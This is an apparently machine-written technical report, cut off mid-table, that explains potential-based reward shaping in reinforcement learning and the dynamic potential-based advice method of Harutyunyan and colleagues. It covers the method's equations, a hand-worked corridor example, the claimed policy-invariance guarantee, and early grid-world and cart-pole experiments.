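# Turning an advisor's arbitrary reward into potential-based advice, and why its guarantee failed

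## What problem was the method meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. This can take a very long time when rewards are rare. An agent rewarded only at the exit of a maze has to reach the exit by chance before it can learn anything about the way there. Reward shaping means giving the agent extra rewards along the way. The name comes from experimental psychology, where B. F. Skinner found that to train a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement towards the lever.

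An agent given extra rewards may learn to collect them and neglect its task. An older technique, shaping with potentials, protects the agent's best behaviour, but advisors find it awkward to use. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) built on this technique in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. They proposed a way for an outside advisor to write any extra reward she liked, and claimed that the agent's best behaviour would stay the same. That claim later turned out to be false.

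### Rewards, values and the Sarsa update

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T (the chance of each next state s' after action a in state s), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. With γ = 1, the problem is undiscounted and every reward counts in full. M denotes the original problem, the task with its own reward R.

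A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The action value of a policy, Q^π(s,a), is the expected discounted sum of reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher action value for any state and action. Its values carry a star, Q*. An agent that knew Q* would need no further planning, because it could simply take the action with the highest value in whatever state it found itself. This is the greedy choice:

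π(s) = argmax_a Q(s,a)

The greedy choice in a state depends only on how the actions there rank by value. Adding 100 to the value of every action in the state leaves that choice unchanged, but adding 100 to just one of them may well change it. Nearly all the mathematics of safe shaping is about which of these two effects the extra reward has on Q.

The agent starts out ignorant of Q* and has to estimate it. Sarsa is one of the standard learning rules, and its name lists what it uses: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. Suppose the agent takes a in s, receives r, lands in s' and there picks a'. Sarsa computes the temporal-difference error δ and moves its old estimate a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way towards the new evidence:

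δ = r + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the next pair has an estimated value of 5 and γ is 0.9, then δ = 1 + 4.5 − 2 = 3.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to 2.35. The rule rests on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation, which the true values of any policy satisfy:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[Q^π(s',a')]

Once the estimates satisfy it, the errors average zero and the estimates stop drifting. Until then, the agent learns each estimate partly from another estimate. In its basic form, the rule carries information about a distant reward back one step per visit, which is a large part of why learning is slow when rewards are rare.

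Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent actually follows, including its exploration. The agent usually explores by the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Q-learning, a similar method, replaces Q(s',a') in the error with the highest value available in s', so it learns about the greedy policy even while the agent explores. Both methods converge under standard conditions, mainly that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Sarsa reaches the optimal policy only if exploration also fades.

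### The bicycle that rode in circles

In its most general form, shaping replaces the reward R with R + F, where F is the shaping reward. The agent then learns in a shaped problem M', which has the same states, actions and transitions as M but a different reward. A policy that does well in M' should ideally also do well in M, but this isn't guaranteed when F is chosen freely.

The standard cautionary case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). The agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. It learned with Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa that spreads each error back over the recently visited states and actions. In the first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with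 a radius of 20 to 50 metres. This was a very good policy under those rewards, because the agent earned reward whenever the circle took it closer to the goal and lost none when it moved away.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the case to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, the last step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If a bonus of 3 is added for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives +2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever and accumulate unlimited reward, whereas going straight to the goal gives only 3 × 2 + 100 = 106.

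*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) collects several cases like the bicycle, including a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

### Shaping with potentials

The bicycle's trouble was that progress earned reward while its reversal cost nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, removed the asymmetry by restricting the form of F. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives the discounted difference in potential across each transition:

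F(s,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If the potentials in Klassen's row of positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9, a step forward still adds 3 to the reward, but a step back now subtracts 3. A step forward and a step back together give +2 − 4 = −2, the same total as without the shaping reward, so the agent no longer gains by going back and forth.

That this works for every potential and every task follows from a short calculation. Take any sequence of states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, and call the discounted sum of its original rewards G. In the shaped problem the same sequence earns

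G' = G + [γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s_1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s_1). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s_2) and the third takes it away again. Each potential comes in once as the place the agent is arriving at and once as the place it is leaving, with the same discount both times, so the sum collapses like a telescope. If the sequence runs on without end, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, whatever remains at the far end shrinks to nothing. Only the very first term has no partner:

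G' = G − Φ(s_0)

Averaging over all the sequences that can follow from taking action a in state s turns this into a statement about action values:

Q_M'(s,a) = Q_M(s,a) − Φ(s)

The leftover −Φ(s) does not depend on the action. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the actions keep their ranking and the greedy choice is the same in M' as in M. This is called policy invariance, and it means that a policy that is optimal in the original problem stays optimal after shaping and is what the agent ends up following. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, not only the optimal one, so a policy that is close to optimal in M' is equally close in M. This matters in practice because real agents stop learning before they are perfect.

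Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the task's transitions and rewards, potential differences are the only shaping rewards guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. For any other shaping reward F, there is some task in which F changes the optimal policy. Such an F may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer cannot be sure of that without analysing the task.

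The ideal potential for a state is its optimal value, the most reward the agent can expect to collect from there. With that potential, every state in the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero, which leaves very little to learn. Designers don't know these values beforehand, so they use their own estimate of how good each state is. In a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Klassen's slides use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward from that state to the goal.

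Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why such shaping is harmless. An agent that receives no shaping reward, but whose Q estimates start at the potential instead of zero, makes the same updates throughout learning as the shaped agent. For a broad class of policies, the two behave identically. A fixed potential is in effect an initial guess at the values, and a learner that converges will eventually correct it if it is wrong.

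### What happens when an episode ends

The calculation above lets the sequence run on for ever. Many tasks come in episodes that stop, because the agent reaches a goal, or falls over, or runs out of time. If an episode stops after N steps, the last potential never meets its partner, and the shaped return is

G' = G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential is still harmless, but the final one can do harm because the agent's actions help determine where and when the episode ends. Suppose that, with no discounting, one action from some state leads immediately to an exit worth 10 and another to an exit worth 8. If the designer gives the first exit a potential of 0 and the second a potential of 5, the shaped totals (without the −Φ(s_0) common to both) are 10 and 13, so the agent will learn to take the worse exit.

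The fix is to set the potential to zero at the end of every episode. Forbes and colleagues credit it, for episodes of this kind, to work by Grześ in 2017. The condition applies wherever the episode ends. If a time limit cuts the episode off in a state that ordinarily has a potential of 7, that state's potential counts as zero on that occasion. On the final step the agent then receives 0 − Φ(s), so it loses whatever potential it has built up. In Klassen's row the goal kept a potential of 9. This did no harm, but only because there was no discounting and every ride that ended did so at the same goal, so all of them gained the same amount. Subtracting 9 from every potential in the row would satisfy the condition and leave each shaping reward unchanged.

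### Potentials over actions, and potentials that change

A potential over states can tell the agent that one place is better than another. It has no direct way to tell it that in this place it should turn left. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action too. In what they call look-ahead advice the shaping reward is

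F(s,a,s',a') = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

The sum telescopes as before, except that the unpaired first term now contains the action:

Q_M'(s,a) = Q_M(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

This time shaping shifts the values of the actions in a state by different amounts, which can change their order. Suppose going left is worth 5 in the original problem and going right is worth 4. An advisor correctly favors left, giving it a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. In the shaped problem, left is worth 2 and right is still worth 4, so the good advice causes an agent that acts greedily on its learned values to go right.

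Wiewiora and colleagues repaired this by changing how the agent picks its actions. It adds the potential back before comparing:

π(s) = argmax_a [Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a)]

This is the biased greedy choice. It restores 5 and 4 in the example, and in general it undoes exactly the offset that the potential left in Q. With a potential over states alone the agent can skip the step, since adding the same number to every action changes nothing. With a potential over actions the guarantee depends on it. There is a second complication, a smaller one: the shaping reward now depends on the next action a', and so on the policy the agent is following, whereas an ordinary reward depends only on the transition. (Wiewiora and colleagues also proposed a look-back version that uses the previous action instead.)

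The potentials so far are fixed before learning starts. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, asked what happens if the potential of a state changes while the agent is learning, as it will when a program builds the potential automatically from experience. Their shaping reward reads off each potential at the moment the agent enters the state:

F(s,t,s',t') = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t)

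Here t is the time when the agent arrived in s, and t' is the later time when it arrived in s'. On arriving in s', the agent receives γΦ(s',t'). On leaving, it gives up Φ(s',t'), with the potential still taken at the arrival time t', even if the potential of s' has since changed. The pairs therefore still cancel, leaving −Φ(s,t), the negative of the starting state's potential at the starting time. This term does not depend on the action, so the ranking of the actions stays the same, provided the agent chooses by comparing their values, as greedy and ε-greedy agents do.

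Some researchers had thought that an agent's behaviour could not converge until its reward stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with potentials that keep changing. Their agent learned to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, losing 1 per step and earning 100 at the goal. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the random potential ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which tended to encourage the agent to move away from the goal. They ran every condition 100 times for 1,000 episodes, using Q-learning and exploration that faded out over the first 500 episodes. In each condition, the agent learned the 41-step route. The shaped agents took longer, as one would expect when the advice was either noise or mostly wrong. One small maze would be weak evidence by itself, but it illustrates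 a result that rests mainly on the proof.

A potential that changes during learning no longer amounts to a first guess at the values, because no starting estimate can anticipate later changes. Devlin and Kudenko treated this as an advantage, since it lets a designer keep steering the agent's exploration. But it also means that Wiewiora's reassuring picture of a first guess corrected by experience no longer applies.

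The 2015 method uses both extensions at once, with potentials that depend on the action and also change over time.

### Why an advisor would rather write a reward

Harutyunyan and colleagues separate two difficulties with potentials. The first, efficacy, is finding the potential that speeds up learning the most. The second, specification, is expressing what an advisor knows as a potential. Their paper is mainly about specification, because much of what people know about a task concerns behaviour. Someone watching a learner can often say "yes, do that here" without being able to put a number on how good each situation is.

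Their example is as small as it could be. An expert wants to encourage action a in state s. She sets Φ(s,a) = 1 and leaves the potential at zero everywhere else. The agent then takes a in s and moves on to some other pair (s',a'), and in an undiscounted problem the shaping reward for doing so is

F(s,a,s',a') = Φ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = 0 − 1 = −1

The agent has followed the advice and received a penalty. It does receive the +1 the expert intended, but one step early, on the transition that brings it into s with a as its next action.

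Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the potential discourages the favoured behaviour. This correctly describes the reward signal but is a little unfair to look-ahead advice as Wiewiora and colleagues designed it, because an agent that makes the biased greedy choice adds the 1 back when it compares actions. If all its estimates start at zero, such an agent will try a first in state s, since a scores 1 and the alternatives score 0. This advantage disappears only once repeated penalties have lowered the estimate for a to −1, and after that the advice no longer favours a. The advice therefore does encourage a at first, but the expert asked for a reward of +1 each time the agent does the right thing, and she got a different signal whose effect she would have to work out through the algebra.

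The advisor could try to repair the potential by hand. For the step out of (s,a) to give a reward of +1, the pairs that come after it need a potential of 2. But then a step out of one of those pairs gives −2 if the next pair still has a potential of zero. To cancel that penalty, she has to give the next pair a potential of 2 as well, and so on through the state space. This requires her to know which states follow from which actions, but an advisor may not know these transition probabilities, and the agent is learning without them.

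The expert would like to write the shaping reward itself, which we call the advisor reward, R†. Setting F = R† can change the optimal policy, as in the bicycle example. Harutyunyan and colleagues instead looked for a potential, derived from R†, whose differences would approximately equal R†. The agent would then receive roughly the reward the expert had written, while the telescoping sum still left the optimal policy unchanged. They proposed that the agent learn this potential during training, as a secondary value function.

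Researchers who later re-examined the method said that an ideal shaping method should accept any reward function as advice, leave the optimal policy unchanged whatever the advice, and help the agent learn faster than it would alone when the advice is good. Adding R† directly to the reward meets the first demand but not the second. State potentials meet the second, and with a well-chosen potential the third, but not the first, because some advisors cannot express their knowledge in that form. The third demand has to be limited to good advice because bad advice can slow learning even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as happened when Devlin and Kudenko gave their agents misleading potentials.

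## How does the method turn an advisor's reward into a potential?

An advisor who sets potentials by hand has to allow for everything that happens after the action she wants to encourage. In a draft of their 2015 paper, Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a case in which the advice cancels out. The advisor favours action a in two states, s_1 and s_2, and gives both pairs a potential of 1, not knowing that a leads from s_1 to s_2. An undiscounted agent that follows her advice twice running then receives 1 − 1 = 0 for the first step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, a slight penalty. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping* (2015), Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues give this problem as their reason for not using the advice directly as a potential. They also tried doing so and found it inferior, but left the results out of the paper.

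The potential of a state-action pair therefore has to account for all the advisor reward further along the agent's path. Action values do this for ordinary reward, and Sarsa can learn them from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. So Harutyunyan and colleagues have the agent learn a second set of action values alongside Q, based on the advisor reward R†, and use these as the potential Φ. The potential keeps changing as the agent learns these values, so the method is called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA).

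### The algorithm

The agent keeps two tables, Q and Φ, each with one entry for every pair of state and action. Q learns from the task's reward plus the shaping reward. Φ, the secondary value function, learns from the advisor reward with its sign reversed:

R^Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a)

It has its own learning rate, β, separate from the learning rate α for Q. One run of the method goes as follows.

1. Set every Φ(s,a) to zero and give Q any starting values. Begin an episode in a state s and choose an action a there by the ε-greedy rule, using Q.
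2. Take a. Observe the reward r and the next state s', and read off the advisor's reward R†(s,a).
3. Choose the next action a' in s', again by the ε-greedy rule using Q.
4. Compute the temporal-difference error for Φ: δ^Φ = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a).
5. Save the old value of Φ(s,a), then update the table: Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + βδ^Φ.
6. Compute the shaping reward from the new table and the saved value: F = γΦ_new(s',a') − Φ_old(s,a).
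7. Update Q by Sarsa, with F added to the reward: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + F + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)].
8. Let s' and a' become the current state and action, and return to step 2.

If s' ends the episode, both Φ(s',a') and Q(s',a') count as zero. This is the usual condition for shaping in episodic tasks, and *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about DPBA. At a goal, this needs no extra step because the value of a finished episode is already zero, but when a time limit ends the episode, the programmer has to set the zero explicitly.

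The agent chooses the next action a' using Q, not Φ, and then takes it, so Φ comes to estimate the negative of the advisor reward the agent will collect under the policy it is following. Brys and colleagues therefore say that the agent must learn Φ with an on-policy rule such as Sarsa, which evaluates the policy in use. This holds even when the main learner is Q-learning. In the 2016 paper *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues trained an agent to play a Mario game using a variant of Q-learning for the task and Sarsa for the potential.

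If each action had only one outcome and the agent learned Φ by Q-learning, Φ(s,a) would settle at −R†(s,a) plus γ times the highest Φ available in the next state s'. The shaping reward would then fall short of R† by γ times the gap between that highest value and Φ(s',a'). Since Φ counts advisor reward as negative, the highest Φ belongs to the action that leads to the least advisor reward. An agent that kept following the advice would therefore receive a shaping reward smaller than R† at every step.

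Steps 5 and 6 use two versions of Φ, written Φ_t before the update and Φ_{t+1} after it. In the notation of the paper, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s',a') − Φ_t(s,a)

In a table, the update changes only the entry for (s,a), so the choice of which version supplies Φ(s',a') matters only when the next pair is the same as the current one. This happens when an agent pushes against a wall, stays where it is, and pushes again. The choice matters more in large tasks, where the agent computes its values from parameters shared by many states instead of keeping a table, so an update for one pair also changes the values of others.

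The 2020 preprint writes the error in step 4 with Φ_{t+1}(s',a'), so the agent at the wall would need the updated value to compute the update. The journal version, *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021), uses Φ_t(s',a'), as the 2015 paper does.

The extra work is modest. The agent does one more Sarsa update per step, and the second table is as large as the first.

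### Why the advice enters with a minus sign

It may look perverse to learn from the negative of what the advisor wrote. The explanation is in the Bellman equation for Φ. Once the estimates are right, and if we ignore chance for the moment, they satisfy

Φ(s,a) = −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s',a')

Moving R† to one side and the potentials to the other gives

γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = R†(s,a)

The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent receives exactly the reward the advisor specified. If Φ were learned from +R†, the same rearrangement would give F = −R†, and the agent would lose a point each time it did what the advisor wanted.

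We can also think of Φ as the negative of the advisor reward still to come. Suppose the agent is about to collect three more points of advisor reward, so Φ is −3. It takes an advised action worth one point, which leaves two points to come and raises Φ to −2. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for this increase. In ordinary shaping, a designer gives high potentials to promising places, but here the places with the most advisor reward ahead have the lowest potentials. If the advisor reward is never negative, Φ starts at zero and never rises above it.

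### A corridor worked by hand

The following example was invented for this report. A corridor has three cells, A, B and C, and an exit beyond C. The agent starts in A, can go left or right, and earns a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere. The advisor gives 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and β is 0.5. All values of Φ start at zero, and for now the agent always goes right.

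When the agent leaves A in the first episode, both potentials in F are zero, so F = 0 − 0 = 0 and the agent receives no advice. But the error for Φ is −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, and adding half of it to the table makes Φ(A,right) = −0.5. The same happens in B and C.

In the second episode, the step from A earns Φ(B,right) − Φ(A,right) = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, still nothing. The step from B likewise earns 0. The step from C leads to the exit, where the potential is zero, so F = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The advice has begun to arrive, at the far end of the corridor first. Later episodes carry it back towards the start:

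| Episode | F on leaving A | F on leaving B | F on leaving C | Φ for going right in A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.50, −1.38, −0.88 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | −1.94, −1.63, −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 | −2.53, −1.88, −0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.00 | −2.93, −1.99, −1.00 |

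Φ is approaching −3, −2 and −1, which is minus the number of advised steps left, and F is approaching 1 in every cell. The shaping reward is also used to update Q. With α = 0.1 and Q starting at zero, Q(C,right) is 0.1 after the first episode, with or without shaping. In the second episode, the reward at the exit is 1 + 0.5 with shaping and 1 without it, so Q(C,right) rises to 0.24 instead of 0.19.

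Advice reaches the later steps before it reaches the first one. In A, the agent gets no shaping reward until the fourth episode, and in a longer corridor it would wait longer. Even if the advisor knows from the outset that going right is a good idea everywhere, the agent has to learn this before it can use it.

F can differ even more from the advisor's reward on steps the agent has seldom tried. Suppose that in the seventh episode the agent goes from A to B, steps back to A for the first time, and then goes right again. Φ(B,left) is still at its initial value of 0, so the first step from A gives F = 0 + 2.53 = 2.53, far more than the advisor's reward of 1. The error for Φ on that step is −1 + 0 + 2.53 = 1.53, and adding half of it raises Φ(A,right) from −2.53 to −1.77. The advisor's reward for the step back is 0, but the agent receives a penalty of F = −1.77 − 0 = −1.77. The error δ^Φ is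 also −1.77, so Φ(B,left) drops to −0.88. If the agent steps back again in the next episode, F is about −1.2, and with enough repetitions the penalty fades to zero.

### How closely the shaping reward matches the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues make this precise in three stages. The first covers the period when Φ is still changing. Substituting the definition of δ^Φ into the shaping reward gives

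F = R†(s,a) + δ^Φ + γ[Φ_{t+1}(s',a') − Φ_t(s',a')]

The agent receives the advisor reward plus two errors. One error, the last term, is the change that the current update makes to the next pair's potential. In a table it is zero except in cases like the agent at the wall. The more important error is δ^Φ, which measures how far Φ still is from satisfying its Bellman equation on this step. In the corridor, δ^Φ was −1 on every step of the first episode, which cancelled the +1 advice. On the first step back it was −1.77.

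For the second stage, suppose that the agent's policy stays fixed and that Φ has converged to its correct values for that policy, written Φ^π. Then

F = R†(s,a) + γ(Φ^π(s',a') − E[Φ^π(s',a')])

The term in brackets is the difference between the potential of the next pair the agent reached and the average potential over all the pairs it might have reached. It remains after learning has finished, because chance still decides where the action leads and perhaps which action comes next. Suppose an advised action worth 1 is equally likely to lead to a pair with a potential of −4 or one with a potential of −2, and γ is 0.9. The average potential is −3, so instead of the advised 1, the agent receives 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1 half the time and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 the other half.

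In the third stage, averaging over the possible next states and actions makes the bracket vanish, since the average distance from an average is zero:

E[F] = R†(s,a)

In the example, 0.1 and 1.9 do average to 1. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this result shaping in expectation. Suay and colleagues give a shorter argument: the error δ^Φ equals −R† + F and is zero at convergence, so F = R†. This holds at every step only if neither the environment nor the policy involves chance. Otherwise, only the average error is zero.

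The leftover term gives the agent more now if it can expect less from the advisor later, and on average this makes no difference. In the example, the agent gets 1.9 when it lands where two points of advisor reward remain and only 0.1 when it lands where four remain. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret the term as extra encouragement for transitions that turn out "better than expected". That holds when "better" means a higher Φ, but a higher Φ means that less advisor reward lies ahead.

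The result also assumes that Φ can represent the right values. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention in a footnote that an agent using an approximation instead of a table will have an additional, unavoidable error.

### Learning at two speeds

All of this assumes a fixed policy, but the agent's policy keeps changing. The policy depends on Q, and Q depends on Φ through F. The correct values of Φ depend on the policy, so a change in either Q or Φ changes the values the other should learn.

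Harutyunyan and colleagues deal with this by having Φ learn much faster than Q. They require the learning rates to satisfy

α_t/β_t → 0 as t → ∞

so that the steps in Q eventually become negligible compared with those in Φ. Over the time that Φ needs to settle, Q then hardly moves, and the policy is as good as fixed. Over the much longer time that Q needs to change noticeably, Φ has long since caught up. Rates of α_t = 1/t and β_t = 1/t^0.6 would do. After a thousand steps α is about 6% of β, and after a million it is 0.4%. Both also meet the usual conditions for learning rates, which have to shrink fast enough for the noise to die out but slowly enough for the agent to recover from a bad start.

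The paper sketches how the theory of two-timescale stochastic approximation would apply to these paired processes. The argument would combine the updates of Q and Φ into a single update of a longer list of parameters, check two assumptions, and apply a theorem from Borkar and Meyn (2000). The full argument is "left out for clarity of exposition", with a reference to a similar proof for temporal-difference learning with gradient correction. That proof is about evaluating a fixed policy, but here the policy changes with Q, and an ε-greedy policy changes abruptly whenever two actions swap places in the ranking. A complete proof would have to deal with this, so the convergence of Φ is plausible but not established.

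Researchers have been less strict in practice. Harutyunyan and colleagues let α decay exponentially and kept β constant in their experiments. This satisfies the condition on the ratio, but not the usual conditions on each rate by itself, because α shrinks too fast and β doesn't shrink at all. Brys and colleagues recommend a higher learning rate for Φ because the advice then becomes available sooner. In one of their tasks the rate for Φ was two and a half times the rate for Q, which doesn't meet the theoretical condition that the ratio go to zero.

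### The discount factor and the form of the advice

Q and Φ share the discount factor γ. For Φ, γ determines how far the values must move from zero. If the advisor gives 1 on every step and the task never ends, Φ has to fall to −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ is 0.99 and −2 when γ is 0.5. The shaping reward is 1 in both cases, because it is the discounted next potential minus the current one. Harutyunyan and colleagues see no disadvantage for Φ in a smaller γ, and the estimates of Φ settle sooner with one.

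For Q, a small discount factor γ ordinarily means that the agent disregards rewards far in the future. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this matters less with shaping, since the agent learns from the shaped reward straight away how it is doing. They cite a theorem from Ng's 2003 doctoral thesis that a good potential reduces how far ahead an agent needs to look. This argument assumes that the advice is good. Also, γ is part of the definition of the original problem M, so lowering it to help Φ gives the agent a different task, which may have a different best policy, and no result on shaping prevents this.

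The two functions could also have separate discount factors. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention this as future work, and suggest that it could provide a gradient for the agent to follow when advisor rewards are sparse. If Φ uses γ_Φ while Q and F keep γ, the expected shaping reward after convergence works out as

E[F] = R†(s,a) + (γ − γ_Φ)E[Φ(s',a')]

With positive advice, Φ is negative wherever advisor reward lies ahead. The extra term therefore draws the agent towards such places only if γ_Φ is larger than γ, and pushes it away if γ_Φ is smaller.

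In principle, R† can be any function. Brys and colleagues used it to transfer a policy from an easier version of a task, giving the agent 1 whenever it did what the old policy would have done and 0 otherwise. Suay and colleagues inferred a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and used that as R†. Harutyunyan and colleagues recommend keeping R† simple, because the shaping reward matches it only once Φ has converged, and a simple function takes less time to learn. The simple advice they considered gives the same positive constant c for every encouraged action and nothing for the rest. They compare this to shaping in psychology, where the trainer punishes only by withholding a reward.

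They also expect advice that is all positive or all negative to be more robust than a mixture, because of the averages in the formula for F, but they did not test mixtures. An advisor who likes some actions more than others could assign a larger constant to the ones she prefers, or the agent could learn a separate value function for each level of preference. They left inconsistent advice, such as a person might give when judging an agent by eye, for later work because it is less clear what Φ would converge to.

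### The guarantee that the paper claimed

The abstract of the 2015 paper promises a way to use an arbitrary reward function "with the same guarantee" as ordinary shaping with potentials, namely policy invariance. The paper bases this on an equation for the optimal action values in the original problem M and the shaped problem M':

Q*_M'(s,a) = Q*_M(s,a) − Φ_0(s,a)

Φ_0 is the potential as it stood before any learning. Since potentials over actions leave an offset in Q, the agent should in general make the biased greedy choice, and according to this equation the potential to add back is the initial one:

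π(s) = argmax_a [Q(s,a) + Φ_0(s,a)]

If every Φ_0(s,a) is zero, the agent can take the action with the highest Q, as it would without advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues write that "when initialized to 0, the optimal base value function is unaffected." This would make the method convenient, because the advisor could write any reward she likes and the programmer would only have to fill a table with zeros. The claim also doesn't depend on the unfinished argument about the two learning rates. They say that Φ has to converge for F to reproduce the advice, but that policy invariance holds whether it converges or not.

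Other researchers accepted the guarantee. Brys and colleagues wrote that this form of shaping preserves the ranking of all policies and so does not change the task. Suay and colleagues relied on the guarantee to argue that an agent would eventually learn its task even from suboptimal demonstrations.

The guarantee seems to conflict with shaping in expectation. If F equals R† on average, the agent receives much the same reward as if the programmer had added R† directly, and adding a reward directly made the bicycle go in circles. Harutyunyan and colleagues knew of this danger and first tested their agent on a grid-world version of the bicycle problem.

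## What did the first experiments test?

Harutyunyan and colleagues first tested DPBA on a grid-world version of the bicycle problem, then compared it with four other agents on a harder task, balancing a pole. Other researchers later repeated versions of both experiments, and two 2015 papers applied the method to advice from people and to policies learned on easier tasks.

### The grid-world

The agent started in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid and could move up, down, left or right. It received a positive reward for reaching the bottom right corner and nothing anywhere else. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. The shortest route takes 38 steps, but an agent moving at random can easily take thousands to first reach the goal.

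The advisor reward R† was 1 for every move right or down, wherever the agent was. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared three agents: one without advice, one with R† added directly to its reward, and one using DPBA. All three learned with Sarsa, using a discount factor of 0.99, and took a random action 10% of the time. Each agent completed 50 independent runs of 100 episodes.

The agent with the directly added advice got worse over time, as expected. After discounting, the advice along a shortest route adds up to about 32, while an agent that steps right and left forever collects about 50. If a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, it can collect 100 by pushing against the right-hand wall forever. So unless the reward at the goal is large, the agent does better by never reaching it.

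The DPBA agent had the same advice, yet it learned to reach the goal, and much faster than the agent without advice. A calculation with the experiment's settings suggests how it avoided the trap. The first time it pushes against the right-hand wall twice in a row, the update lowers Φ for that state-action pair from 0 to −0.1. The shaping reward is then 0.99 × (−0.1) − 0, or about −0.1, whereas the agent given the advice directly as a reward gets +1. If the DPBA agent keeps pushing, its shaping reward stays negative for about 95 pushes and reaches 0.6 only after a thousand. These early negative rewards encourage it to try other actions, and it may well find the goal first. But the shaping reward for pushing eventually approaches 1, so 100 successful episodes don't show that the agent would stay out of the trap if it trained for much longer.

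Harutyunyan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a fixed potential of x + y, which rises by 1 with every move right or down, does better than DPBA at the beginning because the agent doesn't have to learn that potential. They left it out of the comparison because it uses knowledge about states, and they wanted to compare two ways of using the same advice about actions.

### Balancing a pole

In the second task, cart-pole, a pole stands on a cart that the agent pushes left or right. The agent observes the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. Its only reward is a penalty if the pole tips more than 45 degrees, which ends the episode. The cart can't crash at the ends of its track. An episode counts as a success if the pole stays up for 10,000 steps.

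The advisor gave a reward of 0.1 each time the agent pushed the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. One agent added this advice directly to its reward, a second used it as a potential (Φ = R†), and a third used DPBA. A fourth agent instead had a fixed potential that fell as the pole's angle from upright grew. This potential needs an exact measurement of the state, which an outside observer may not have. A fifth agent had no help.

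Harutyunyan and colleagues tuned the discount factor γ separately for each agent, and also ran all five with γ = 0.8, the best value for the agent without help. The table shows how many steps each agent kept the pole up, averaged over 50 runs of 100 episodes.

| Agent | Tuned γ | Last 10 episodes, tuned γ | All episodes, tuned γ | Last 10 episodes, γ = 0.8 | All episodes, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
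| No advice | 0.8 | 5114.7 | 3121.8 | 5114.7 | 3121.8 |
| Advice added directly | 0.99 | 9511.0 | 6820.6 | 6357.1 | 3405.2 |
| Advice as the potential | 0.99 | 8618.4 | 3962.5 | 80.1 | 65.8 |
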